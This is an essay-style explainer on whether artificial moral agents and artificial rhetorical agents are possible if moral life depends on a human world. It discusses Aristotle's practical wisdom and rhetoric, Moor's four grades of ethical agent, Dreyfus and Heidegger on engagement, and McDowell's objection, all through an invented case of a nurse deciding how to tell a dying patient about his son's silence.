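# Can there be artificial moral agents and artificial rhetorical agents if moral life depends on a human world?

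## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An artificial moral agent is a built system that itself makes moral decisions and acts on them. An artificial rhetorical agent is a built system that itself addresses an audience in order to persuade, rather than merely carrying a human speaker's message. Philosophers have discussed artificial moral agents under that name since at least 2000, mostly within machine ethics, the field that studies how robots and programs might themselves behave ethically. Rhetoricians have a similar debate, which has grown as computers have become able to hold a conversation. People in both fields disagree about whether such agents are possible, and much of the disagreement is about how far moral judgement and persuasion depend on living a human life among other people.

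In an invented case, a nurse on a palliative ward looks after a man who has perhaps a week to live. Ten days ago, at his request, she wrote to his estranged son, who has not replied. The man asked about it on Monday and has not asked since. The nurse has to decide whether to tell him, and if so whether to do it tonight, while he is tired but lucid, or wait until his sister visits on Thursday. She also has to choose her words. "He hasn't answered" and "I haven't heard anything yet" report the same fact, but some patients would take the softer version as a kindness, while others would see through it and resent it.

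Deciding whether and when to speak takes what Aristotle called *phronesis* (adjective "phronetic"), or practical wisdom, which is the capacity to see what a particular situation calls for and to act well in it. Finding the words takes rhetoric, which in Aristotle's sense is the ability to see the available means of persuasion in each case, and so covers far more than speeches. The two are hard to separate at a bedside. *Widening Applications Of Phronesis In The Clinic And Beyond* (2010) argues for a fusion of rhetorical activity and medical practice, and calls what joins them practical wisdom. Riggs (2018), in *Persuasive Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that a moral agent must first be a rhetorical agent, able to persuade and to be persuaded. The nurse, for example, might walk in determined to tell the man everything and then change her mind because of something he says.

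His son's silence matters because he is a father, because people expect letters to be answered, because people near death often want to settle old quarrels, and because a nurse may raise things that a stranger may not. The human world is this set of connected purposes, practices, roles and relationships, within which things and situations matter to people. It is distinct from the physical environment, since the whole decision depends on the missing letter even though that letter is not a physical thing in the room.

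Computation is the transformation of symbols or numbers by a definite procedure. It includes what a trained neural network does, even though nobody wrote the network's rules by hand. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat moral judgement as computation. They describe a moral problem by its breadth (how many beings count as morally relevant) and its depth (how much inference it takes to work out how their interests affect one another). An agent with finite resources has to trade one against the other. The nurse could think in depth about the father alone, or in less depth about the father, the son, the sister and the patient in the next bed. On this view, ethical theories are efficient strategies for different kinds of problem rather than competing accounts of what morality truly is.

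### Aristotle's kinds of knowledge

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which lists five states through which the soul reaches truth. Three of them bear on the nurse's work: scientific knowledge (*episteme*), craft (*techne*, "art" in older translations) and practical wisdom. The other two, intuitive reason and philosophic wisdom, concern first principles and the highest objects of knowledge.

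Scientific knowledge is of things that could not be otherwise. It is a capacity to demonstrate, which means deriving a conclusion from starting-points one already knows, and it can be taught. Nobody deliberates about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Craft and practical wisdom both deal with things that could be otherwise, so we can deliberate about them. But craft aims at a product separate from the making, as a builder builds for the sake of the house. Practical wisdom leads to action, and good action is itself the end. Aristotle defines practical wisdom as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". Reeve (2006) points out in *Aristotle on the Virtues of Thought* that the three definitions are parallel, describing capacities for showing, for making and for acting.

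*Episteme and Techne*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that the English words can mislead because they carry modern assumptions about theory and practice. Much of what doctors call science would not qualify under the strict account in Book VI, because a drug's effect on a given patient could be otherwise.

Aristotle distinguishes craft from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate and accidental errors. In a craft, the person who errs on purpose is better than the one who errs unintentionally, but in practical wisdom that person is worse. A nurse who deliberately ties a bad bandage to show a student what one looks like displays her skill. If she deliberately picked the cruellest moment to mention the son, nobody would call her wise for identifying it accurately. Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set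 oneself. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires the right goal, and wickedness distorts a person's view of the goal. He therefore concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. A machine that found efficient means to any goal its owner chose would be clever in this sense, but that alone would not make it practically wise.

Practical wisdom also has to deal with particulars. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. The nurse may know the general truth that dying people deserve honesty, but she still has to see whether this man has stopped asking because he is afraid of the answer or because he has already guessed it. Aristotle compares this to perception, like seeing that a figure is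 a triangle. Young people become good geometers, he says, but a young person of practical wisdom "cannot be found", because particulars become familiar through experience and the young have had little. So he advises listening to the undemonstrated opinions of older and experienced people, because experience has given them "an eye".

Aristotle does not reserve the term "practical wisdom" only for humans. He observes that what is good differs for humans and fish, and that people ascribe practical wisdom even to animals that show foresight about their own lives. In each case the wisdom concerns the good of the creature that has it. He had no reason to ask what that good would be for a machine.

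### Moor's four grades of ethical agent

The pump that delivers the man's morphine affects him for better or worse, as the nurse does, but hardly anyone would call it a moral agent in the sense in which she is one. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted out such differences in a 2006 paper, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. He distinguished four grades, and in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) he restated them with examples, to which the ward can add its own:

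- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An email filter that dropped the son's reply into a spam folder would be another.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Cash machines that pay out the right amount belong to this grade, and so does a morphine pump that refuses a dose above a set limit.
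- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to go to fiction for his example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A program that weighed the man's claim to the truth against his likely distress, and concluded that the news should wait for his sister, would be a modest case.
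- A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (states of mind that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, and thought they could make progress without settling whether a robot could ever be a full agent. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The step up to full agency looks larger, and the roboticist Alan Winfield describes it as a very wide gap in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*.

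Which grades on this scale count as artificial moral agents depends on what an author means by a moral decision. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, include implicit, explicit and full agents but exclude ethical-impact agents, which make no moral decisions. Two of the co-authors, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, want machines that make ethical decisions and act on them but lack the qualities that let people hold humans responsible. They see this lack as an advantage because blame then stays with the designers. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues instead that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all.

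Nobody doubts that dose-limiting pumps exist, or that a program can apply ethical principles to a description of a case. The dispute is about whether a machine could reach the full grade, and whether Moor's three features are the right requirements for it.

It is also unclear which systems count as artificial rhetorical agents. An automated appointment reminder plainly delivers a message that a person wrote. But a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to converse and act) can compose sentences for one listener that nobody wrote, and it is less obvious who is addressing that listener. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, treats such models as speakers that rhetoricians ought to study. He also coins the term "zero persona" for the machine's makers and owners, whose choices and values shape what it produces.

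### Three meanings of "a machine cannot"

The claim that a machine cannot do what the nurse does has at least three meanings, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the others.

It may mean that the idea is incoherent. On this reading, breaking such news is by its nature something that one person does for another, so "the machine broke it to him gently" misdescribes what happened, much as "the calendar promised" would. Better machines would make no difference, because the objection is not about performance. Moor, by contrast, calls it a "coherent possibility" that robots will one day be good ethical decision-makers, at least in limited situations. Claims of this type depend on definitions, and a definition can assume the answer. Hinton makes that complaint about a 2021 critique of language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, which describes human language use as an exchange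 between individuals who share common ground and model each other's minds. He observes that if communication is by definition between humans, machines are excluded before anyone has examined one.

The remark may instead mean that the idea makes sense but no computer of any design could carry it out. The nurse's decision would then be a task one can succeed or fail at, but computation would be the wrong kind of process for it. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes an argument of this kind from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The paper holds that human moral reasoning requires new actions to cohere with one's existing commitments, and that because of the halting problem no Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can answer questions with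 this constraint. Turing's theorem rules out only a procedure that covers all cases, so the argument also needs the premise that moral judgement requires such a procedure, and it is not obvious that the nurse needs one to decide about Thursday.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) finds virtue ethics hard to analyse in computational terms because the analysis would require a comprehensive computational description of a human being, including history and culture. This makes the task enormous but does not prove that it is impossible.

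Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, show how the conceptual and computational claims can combine. They argue that an artificially intelligent artefact cannot be virtuous in the way Aristotle's practically wise person is, because exercising practical wisdom is neither rule-based nor generalization-based. To support a conclusion about machines, this conceptual claim needs the computational claim that an AI system can have only rules and generalizations.

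The mildest meaning is that present machines do not do it. Vallor, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, lists the faculties that practical wisdom brings together, including situated moral perception, emotional attunement and moral imagination, and states that artificial agents have none of them. She was writing in 2016, before conversational language models, and a claim of this type needs rechecking whenever the machines change. On the ward, someone making it would point out that the hospital's system has not watched this man for three weeks, has no record of how he sounded on Monday, and cannot sit with him afterwards. These limits are contingent. They result from how people now build and place machines and could cease to hold, so an engineer might try to remove them.

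The word "do" is also ambiguous. Selmer Bringsjord says engineers cannot build a robot with practical wisdom, but can build a "zombie" one. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, decline to draw this distinction. They call a machine moral for all practical purposes if people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. Suppose a machine picked the same evening and the same sentence as the nurse. Some of those who say "cannot" would accept that description and still deny that the machine had judged anything or told the man anything.

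### The three positions

Some philosophers and rhetoricians hold that practical wisdom and persuasion are activities of beings who live in a human world, and that no computation can amount to either.

Others reply that this describes the limits of present machines, and that experience and training among people might remove those limits. In *The Aristotelian Robot*, for example, Mendieta and Wagner (2024) point out that humans are not born moral either but become so through socialization, and they recommend Aristotle's ethics as the most promising way to build moral robots.

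A third group denies that agency requires a human world at all. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) sets only three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent, whether or not it is a person. The robot must act with significant autonomy from its programmers and operators, we must be able to make sense of its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and it must behave with an understanding of its responsibility to other moral agents.

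## The case that practical wisdom needs a human world

The view that only beings who live in a human world can have practical wisdom rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Practical wisdom is seeing and doing what a human situation calls for.
2. What a situation calls for shows itself only to someone engaged in the human world.
3. Such engagement is neither a computation nor the product of one.
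4. An artificial agent would be a computing system.

So an artificial agent could not have practical wisdom. Step 3 needs the words "nor the product of one" because a robot's walking is not a computation, but computing produces it, and a defender of machines could say the same about engagement in the human world.

Step 4 is the least controversial. All the systems people now propose as artificial moral agents, including trained neural networks, run on computers. The argument would not apply to an agent grown from living cells.

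Step 1 also has wide support because it stays close to Aristotle. Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who did most to turn steps 2 and 3 into a criticism of computers, had a long dispute about practical wisdom with John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. But *Two Forms of Deliberation* points out that both men took practical wisdom to be a perceptual capacity. The wise person immediately sees which features of a situation require a response, while features that might matter on another day stay in the background.

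Groff and Symons explain what practical wisdom adds to a good character. A nice teenager wants to do the right thing and usually does, because good habits are enough for most situations. But a person might promise to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get the chance to hear a band they have always wanted to see, a night's journey away. The teenager would insist that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult can judge that this particular promise may be broken. Similarly, a kind but newly qualified nurse might believe that patients deserve honesty, and so tell the dying man about his son's silence as soon as she comes on shift.

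### Heidegger's hammer

Martin Heidegger called engagement "being-in-the-world". On his view, people are "in" the world more as someone is in business or in love than as water is in a glass. In *Being and Time* (1927), he denied that a person is first a mind that then makes contact with a collection of objects.

His best-known example is a hammer. A carpenter at work takes it up as something to hammer with, without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and shape and then working out a use for it. Hammering is for fastening boards, the boards are for a house, and the house is for shelter. The hammer is what it is because of its place in this chain of purposes, and the carpenter usually notices its weight only when it is too heavy or the head comes loose. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, adds that in a more threatening setting she might experience the same hammer as a weapon to use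 against an intruder. In both cases she experiences the situation as a whole first, and she can later pick out separate objects and facts from it by abstraction.

The same is true of the missing letter. The nurse sees a father whose son has not answered, without first noticing that no envelope has arrived and looking up what that means.

The purposes that make this possible are mostly unspoken. Dreyfus (1991), in *Reflexão crítica*, summarises Heidegger as holding that people can pick out objects and make sense of their lives because they grew up with shared skills and practices, which work only while they remain in the background. If this is right, nobody could convey the human world to a newcomer in writing, because the writer would be relying on background practices that the newcomer lacked.

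In his 1929–30 lectures, *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, Heidegger said that the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and the human being is world-forming. A stone may lie on a path, but it has no access to the path. A lizard seeks out a warm rock, so it has some access to things around it, but it does not encounter the rock *as* a rock, something it could wonder about or compare with other rocks. Humans do encounter things as the things they are. Defenders of the world argument would group a computer with the stone, because electrical signals reach it but nothing matters to it. Heidegger's contrast helps explain this claim but does not prove it, because it sorts beings by their access to things and leaves open what a built thing would need to have such access. Dreyfus tried to supply the missing argument by looking at how computers work.

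### What early AI assumed

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s when his students told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge in his course obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which hired Hubert to assess its work on artificial intelligence. Hubert wrote a hostile report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1964, and later a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

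Dreyfus was criticising symbolic AI, which represents facts as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. Kelly (1996), in *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science*, lists three assumptions that Dreyfus found in it. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by manipulating symbols. The epistemological assumption is that, even if it does not, a program can formalise what people know. The ontological assumption is that the human world consists of discrete, determinate facts. Brey explains that this last assumption supports the other two, because context-free rules could hardly capture a world that did not divide into independent elements. Heidegger's example of the hammer gives a reason to doubt the ontological assumption.

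Dreyfus's main objection was about relevance. Suppose a program has one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means peppery. It needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means peppery when the text is about spicy food. But a text about spicy food may also describe a plate as hot because it has just left the oven, so the program needs another rule for exceptions. That rule will have exceptions too, and the regress has no obvious end.

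Everyday problems are worse, because it is often unclear what would count as solving them. Someone who locks their keys in the car outside a supermarket might want the keys back, or to drive the car, or just to get home soon. They also cannot list the relevant facts in advance, because facts become relevant as they try different solutions. A window may turn out to be ajar, there may be a wire hanger in the street, or a previous owner may have kept a spare set. Similarly, the sister's visit on Thursday becomes relevant to the nurse's decision only when she considers waiting. Dreyfus thought people cope with this because they are already involved in a situation that matters to them as a whole, and what is relevant stands out from it.

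This supports step 3 well if computing means applying explicit rules to separate facts. But trained neural networks do not work that way, and current language models usually get the right sense of "hot" without anyone having written a rule for it. Step 3 is about every kind of computation, so it needs an argument that also covers learning from examples.

Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions could reach the level of the nice teenager, because habits are regular and machines can learn regularities. They then imagine training it on examples of respect for the individual and of fairness across a population, and asking it to allocate scarce medical resources. It would have to know which principle should prevail in this case. A third set of examples might teach it to choose, but something would still have to determine when that training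 applied.

This is Dreyfus's regress with training sets in place of rules, and it is less convincing in this form. A network can learn from whole cases that involve both respect and fairness, so it need not store the two principles separately and then rank them. Groff and Symons's more basic reason for their conclusion is metaphysical. They hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise nobody can describe as a regular sequence of events, even a probabilistic one. They accept that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must therefore give up the idea that nature consists of such sequences. Readers who think neurons behave in regular ways will want to know how a brain could have this power if a computer could not. Groff and Symons also concede that little of their case would persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian, neither of whom needs the distinction between the teenager and the wise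 adult.

### How people become experts

The Dreyfus brothers also gave an account of what people do instead of following rules. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages in learning to drive or play chess. A novice follows rules about features that can be recognised without experience, "like a computer following a program". The learner driver changes gear at a set speed, and the chess beginner exchanges pieces whenever the points favour it. Following these rules makes the driver stall on a hill and the chess player fall for every sacrifice. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to use looser maxims about things no definition captures, such as the sound of a straining engine or a weakened king's side.

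At the stage of competence, a performer has too much to keep track of, so he chooses a plan and attends only to what bears on it. He has no rule for choosing the plan. He feels euphoria when it succeeds, and he feels his mistakes in the pit of his stomach. Through many such experiences he becomes proficient. A proficient driver simply senses that he is taking a wet bend too fast, but he still has to decide whether to brake. An expert driver lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

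To show how little conscious calculation an expert needs, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard as beeps, about one number a second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. The demonstration is striking, but it involved only one player and concerns only what occupied his attention, while something in his brain was still selecting good moves.

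The brothers claim only that if ethics is a skill like these, it should develop in a similar way. In their example, a child who has learned never to lie tells a murderer where a friend is hiding. After the friend's death, the child feels regret and guilt and adopts a maxim, such as never lying except when the truth might get someone seriously hurt. This maxim will also lead to regret at times. With enough experience, the ethical expert tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any rule.

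People learn from regret in ethics as they learn from stalling in driving. But they have to regret the right things, and the Dreyfuses admit that the standard for this is circular, because expert conduct is whatever accepted ethical experts do and approve of. In an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, Hubert Dreyfus illustrated the point with videos of people giving resuscitation. Beginners could not tell who was good at it. Competent viewers picked out the competent performers, who were following the rules they knew, and only experts recognised the experts.

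The Dreyfuses used this account to reverse the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's well-known theory of moral development, which put reasoning from universal principles at the top of its scale. Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford in order to save his wife, and the men he ranked highest tended to answer that the right to life outweighs the right to property. Carol Gilligan described a girl, Amy, who instead thought about the husband, the wife and the druggist as people with continuing relationships, and looked for a solution they could reach by talking to one another. This answer looked immature on Kohlberg's scale. The Dreyfuses thought it was closer to expertise, because experts try to see the particular case more clearly, whereas principles are used by beginners, or by experts in situations so strange that their intuitions fail. On this view,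 a machine that reasoned quickly and flawlessly from moral principles would still be reasoning as a beginner does.

The account also gives step 2 some support from practice. Patricia Benner applied the five stages in her studies of nursing. Dreyfus told Shields and colleagues that whether a competent nurse became an expert depended partly on how far she let herself get involved. Nurses who felt good when they had helped a patient die with dignity and brought the family in properly, and bad when they had not, could go on improving. Others found failure too painful to face, so they kept their distance, went on juggling rules and burned out. This suggests that people who hold back from a situation do not learn to see what it calls for. It is much weaker evidence about whether some other kind of learner could learn this in another way.

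There are two difficulties in taking this account as support for step 3. First, chess is an odd model for a skill that computers are supposed to lack. Unlike the problem of the locked car, it has a fixed goal and a closed list of relevant facts, and computers have long played it better than any human. So a human skill can involve no conscious rules and still be matched by computation. Second, the Dreyfuses were describing experience. The fact that experts are unaware of calculating does not establish which brain processes make their expertise possible.

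Step 3 claims impossibility, which Dreyfus may not have meant to claim. According to Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, he aimed to offer a description of human reason at least as plausible as the computer model, not to refute that model. Such a description does not establish that step 3 is true. Dreyfus later set out what a successful machine would need. Brey also finds it unclear whether Dreyfus thought a body was necessary for having intelligence or only for developing it. Brey thinks it implausible that a body is necessary for having the capacity for abstract reasoning, since people keep that capacity when they lose the use of their limbs.

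### Making and doing

Alejo Sison and Dulce Redín, of the University of Navarra, reach the same conclusion by a different route in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021). They would reject an artificial moral agent even if it always picked the right evening and the right words, because they think the action would not originate in the machine. They start from Aristotle's account of voluntary action, in which a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows the particulars of what she is doing. An act is involuntary if it is forced from outside or done through ignorance. People deserve moral praise or blame for their voluntary acts, which we judge by what they did, what they intended and the circumstances.

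On this account, a machine's operations are closest to involuntary action. Its energy comes from outside, and so does its goal, which people have fixed in its algorithm. It can look for the best means to that goal, but it cannot adopt a different goal or understand what its goal is for. Sison and Redín then tie voluntary action to life. Even a single-celled organism seeks out food without prompting and turns it into its own substance. Animals also have sensation and movement, and humans also have reason and free choice. Sison and Redín hold that these capacities cannot be separated, so nobody could take free will out of a living human and install it in something that is not alive.

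They also use Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and doing (*praxis*). A chair's quality doesn't depend on whether a joiner or a factory made it. But how a person acts is part of what she does, so giving money out of generosity is a different act from giving it as a publicity stunt. They argue that computers only make things, and that we should judge them only by their products. By this standard, a hospital system that told the man "I haven't heard anything yet" would have produced a well-chosen sentence, but any kindness in it would belong to the people who built the system or put it on the ward.

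An origin "from outside" cannot by itself disqualify an agent, since the nurse did not choose her genes, her native language or the parents who taught her to be gentle. Aristotle holds that each of us is still "somehow responsible" for our own character because we had some part in forming it. If that is the test, a machine would need to take part in forming its own aims. Sison and Redín judge whether it could mostly from their account of the living soul, which they describe as "empirically unverifiable". They are also not fully consistent about how strong their conclusion is. They argue that nothing non-living could be a moral agent, but they also say that if fully general or conscious artificial agents existed, they would not hesitate to recognise those agents' moral agency. At the end they consider making their requirements less centred on humans, but reply that we would then be treating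 AI *as if* it were a moral agent, which they call "fictional ethics".

### McDowell's objection

Sison and Redín's moral agent acts knowingly and on purpose, whereas the Dreyfuses' expert often does not. The Dreyfuses criticise Aristotle for requiring that a just person choose just acts for their own sake, which they say is like praising chess players for their intentions rather than their brilliant moves. They accept the "disturbing" consequence that people may be responsible for actions they did not intend. Anyone who uses both versions of the case against machines therefore has to decide which picture of practical wisdom is correct.

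This was the subject of Dreyfus's dispute with McDowell. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that experience already involves our capacity for concepts, even before we stop to think. Dreyfus attacked this view in a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association. Gehrman and Schwenkler report his claim that skilled people respond directly to their surroundings, without mentally representing the relevant features or their own goals. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes this skilful coping as Dreyfus's paradigm of human intelligence and agency. For example, a person stepping into a lift stands a suitable distance from the other passengers without thinking about it. Dreyfus thought most of ethical life is similar, as when we help a blind person across the street.

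McDowell agrees that the wise person often acts at once, but he denies that her perception is therefore free of concepts or reasons. When the nurse sees that tonight is the time to speak, seeing the situation this way is her reason, and she could give it if the sister asked. Telling the man gently is what doing well consists in on this occasion, not a means to being a good nurse. McDowell also holds that some competing considerations are "silenced" rather than outweighed. The nurse's wish to finish her shift on time would be a good reason on another evening, but here it has no force as a reason.

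Aristotle's text supports McDowell. Aristotle says that in a craft it is enough for the product to turn out well, but a just act must come from someone who knows what she is doing and chooses it for its own sake. *Two Forms of Deliberation* also supports McDowell on grounds of responsibility. If a wise person's acts lie outside the realm of reasons, it is hard to see how anyone could hold her responsible for them. Dreyfus concludes that concepts and self-awareness are absent whenever skill is working, but the paper argues that his evidence does not establish this. An athlete who starts thinking about her throwing hand may throw badly, which shows only that reflection can disrupt skill.

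The objection matters most when an expert is wrong. A nurse with thirty years' experience might steer patients away from painful subjects without following a rule or hesitating, mainly because their distress makes her nights harder. O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, argues that if expert action is absorbed and free of reasons, we cannot ask whether an expert is acting for the wrong reasons. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, similarly complain that no one reading Dreyfus's account would imagine that experts could endanger society.

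In their 1991 paper, the Dreyfuses did leave room for correction. An expert who suspects tunnel vision reviews the events that led her to her view, paying attention to what she overlooked. If her view survives, she talks to people who reached a different one, and each tries to see the case as the other does. They may still disagree, but they should be able to appreciate each other's decisions. This is a sensible description of how good colleagues talk. The Dreyfuses also concede a good deal to McDowell here, because people who explain what made them see a case as they did are giving reasons.

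McDowell's objection changes the emphasis of step 2 but does not refute it. He too thinks that people learn to see what situations call for through an upbringing that teaches them to admire and enjoy the right actions, and that someone without such an upbringing would miss much of this. But he thinks the upbringing teaches concepts and the practice of asking for and giving reasons, as well as bodily skills and unspoken habits.

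McDowell's view weakens step 3 more. Dreyfus's best argument for that step was that engagement contains no representations or concepts, so a computer would have nothing to work on. If McDowell is right, engagement is conceptual throughout, and people can put much of it into words when asked. It doesn't follow that a computer could have it, since McDowell also denies that any set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows, and a system that can state a reason has not necessarily acted on it. But a defender of step 3 now has to explain why computation could never produce a being that responds to reasons, and neither the regress of rules nor the description of absorbed expertise explains that. Sison and Redín's appeal to a living will would explain it for those who accept their account of life.

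## The case that persuasion needs a shared human world

If McDowell is right, the nurse who sees that tonight is the time to speak could tell the sister why. Whether the sister accepts the reason depends on how the nurse puts it and on what the sister already believes, fears and expects of nurses. Rhetoric deals with both. The argument that rhetoric also depends on a human world resembles the four-step argument about practical wisdom. Its premises are that persuasion works with what speaker and listener share, that they share it because they live in the same human world, and that a computing system doesn't live in that world.

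Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that rhetoric concerns things that everyone knows something about and that belong to no particular science. Ordinary people practise it whenever they defend themselves or attack someone else's claim. Like practical wisdom, it deals with what could be otherwise. Nobody tries to persuade the sister that Thursday comes after Wednesday, but the nurse might have to persuade her that her brother should hear about the letter before she arrives. He could also hear about it afterwards or never, and people could reasonably argue for any of these. Most premises in such a discussion are true only in most cases. For example, dying people usually want the truth about their families, but some do not.

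A speaker has three means of persuasion: their character as it comes across in the speech (*ethos*), the emotional state the speech creates in the listener, and argument. Aristotle says that to master them, a speaker must be able to reason logically, understand human character and goodness in their various forms, and understand the emotions and their causes. Most of this is knowledge of people. Emotion matters because it changes how people judge. An aunt who has been angry with her nephew for years will take "he hasn't replied" as proof of what she always said about him, while an aunt who is fond of him will wonder whether he has moved house.

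### The premise that the listener supplies

Aristotle regards persuasion as a sort of demonstration, because people are most convinced when they think something has been proved. The speaker's form of proof is the enthymeme, a deductive argument suited to an audience. It often leaves out premises that listeners already know and can supply themselves. To show that Dorieus had won a contest whose prize was a crown, a speaker only had to say that he had won at the Olympic games, because every Greek knew that the prize there was a crown.

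Suppose the nurse has told the man that his son has not answered, and then adds, "He hasn't sent the letter back, either." Written out in full, her argument is:

- **Stated premise:** The son has not returned the letter.
- **Premise left to the father:** A son who had finished with his father for good would have returned it.
- **Conclusion left to the father:** His son has not finished with him for good.

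The father draws the conclusion himself, and may accept it more readily for that reason. He can draw it only because he knows that returning a letter unopened is a recognised way of breaking off relations. This practice has a history and is dying out, so a listener of twenty who has hardly ever posted a letter might wonder why the nurse made the remark. The unstated premise may also be false, since plenty of people who have cut off a parent would throw the letter away. The same remark could therefore be an honest reason for hope or a way of fobbing him off, depending on what the nurse knows about the son and how much weight she expects the father to give her words.

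The enthymeme shows that a speaker has to know what the listener will take for granted, but not that the speaker must have learned this by living as the listener does. The father supplies the missing premise, so the nurse only has to foresee that he will. She doesn't have to believe the premise, and she might have learned it from novels. Telephone fraudsters know what a frightened pensioner will assume about a call from the bank, without assuming it themselves.

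A defender of the world argument could reply that nobody can reliably foresee such things without having lived among people. This is partly an empirical claim, and it has become harder to defend now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The defender could instead say that using a listener's assumptions from outside the listener's world is manipulation rather than persuasion proper. This requires something of the speaker as well as of the speech, and Aristotle's account of ethos is the natural place to look for that requirement.

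### The speaker of practical wisdom

Aristotle names three things that lead listeners to trust a speaker apart from any proof: good sense, good moral character and goodwill. "Good sense" translates *phronesis*, so practical wisdom is one of the sources of ethos. He explains the list by the ways advice goes wrong. Some advisers lack good sense and form a false opinion, some form a true one but are too dishonest to say it, and some are sensible and honest but don't care enough about the listener to recommend what they know is best. A nurse at the end of a double shift might fail the man in this last way if she goes home without telling him, even though she knows he would want to hear tonight and she would never lie to him.

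Lois Self, in *Rhetoric and Phronesis* (1979), argues that the ideal practitioner of Aristotle's rhetoric is a person of practical wisdom. On her account, rhetoric and practical wisdom both involve reasoned choice, close attention to the particular case, and responsibility for the good of the community. Both also involve the whole person, because a speaker addresses reason and emotion together and a wise person's desires agree with her reason.

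Self's claim is about the ideal speaker, but Aristotle's text leaves room for speakers who fall short of the ideal. Listeners trust someone who *appears* to have the three qualities. (Carolyn Miller, a rhetorician, goes further and treats agency itself as something an audience attributes to a speaker.) Aristotle says this trust should come from the speech rather than the speaker's reputation, so an audience that doesn't know the speaker has little else to check. Rorty (2011) notes that rhetoric draws on understanding, cleverness, calculation, deliberation and good sense. She says that, described in general terms, these are abilities people can in principle exercise successfully without virtues of character, and so can misuse. In the terms of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, such a speaker would be clever but not practically wise.

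If no machine could have practical wisdom, no machine could be Self's ideal speaker. A machine might still be able to persuade people, so experiments in which people change their minds after talking to a language model don't count against her view.

### Emotion in Heidegger's 1924 lectures

In the summer of 1924, three years before *Being and Time*, Heidegger lectured at Marburg on the basic concepts of Aristotle's philosophy and spent much of the course on the *Rhetoric*. He began from Aristotle's claims that human beings live in communities and have *logos*, which Heidegger took to mean primarily speech. He thought the two were connected because people live with one another by talking things over. He read the *Rhetoric* as an interpretation of everyday life with others, including how people listen, form opinions and take one another's word for things, whereas later tradition had mostly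 treated rhetoric as a technique for speechmakers.

On this reading, emotion is how a listener is already placed in a situation before anyone speaks, and not only a feeling that the speaker stirs up. Heidegger paid particular attention to fear. Aristotle had observed that people fear what is close, so although everyone knows that he will die, the thought troubles few people while death is far off. Aristotle had also observed that fear makes people deliberate, as long as they have some hope of a way out. To a frightened person, some things already stand out as threats and others as possible refuges, which gives her something to deliberate about.

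The man on the ward is in this position. For years he could put off writing to his son until next month, and now he can't. The nurse's remark about the letter has force because he already had this concern before she spoke.

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger added that a speaker speaks from within a mood as well as to one. This is the strongest reason to think that persuasion needs a shared world and not just a well-informed speaker. The nurse has parents, has quarrelled with people and will die. Her sense of what might persuade the man comes partly from having been affected by the same sorts of things as he has, whereas a system that nothing affected would have to work from descriptions of them.

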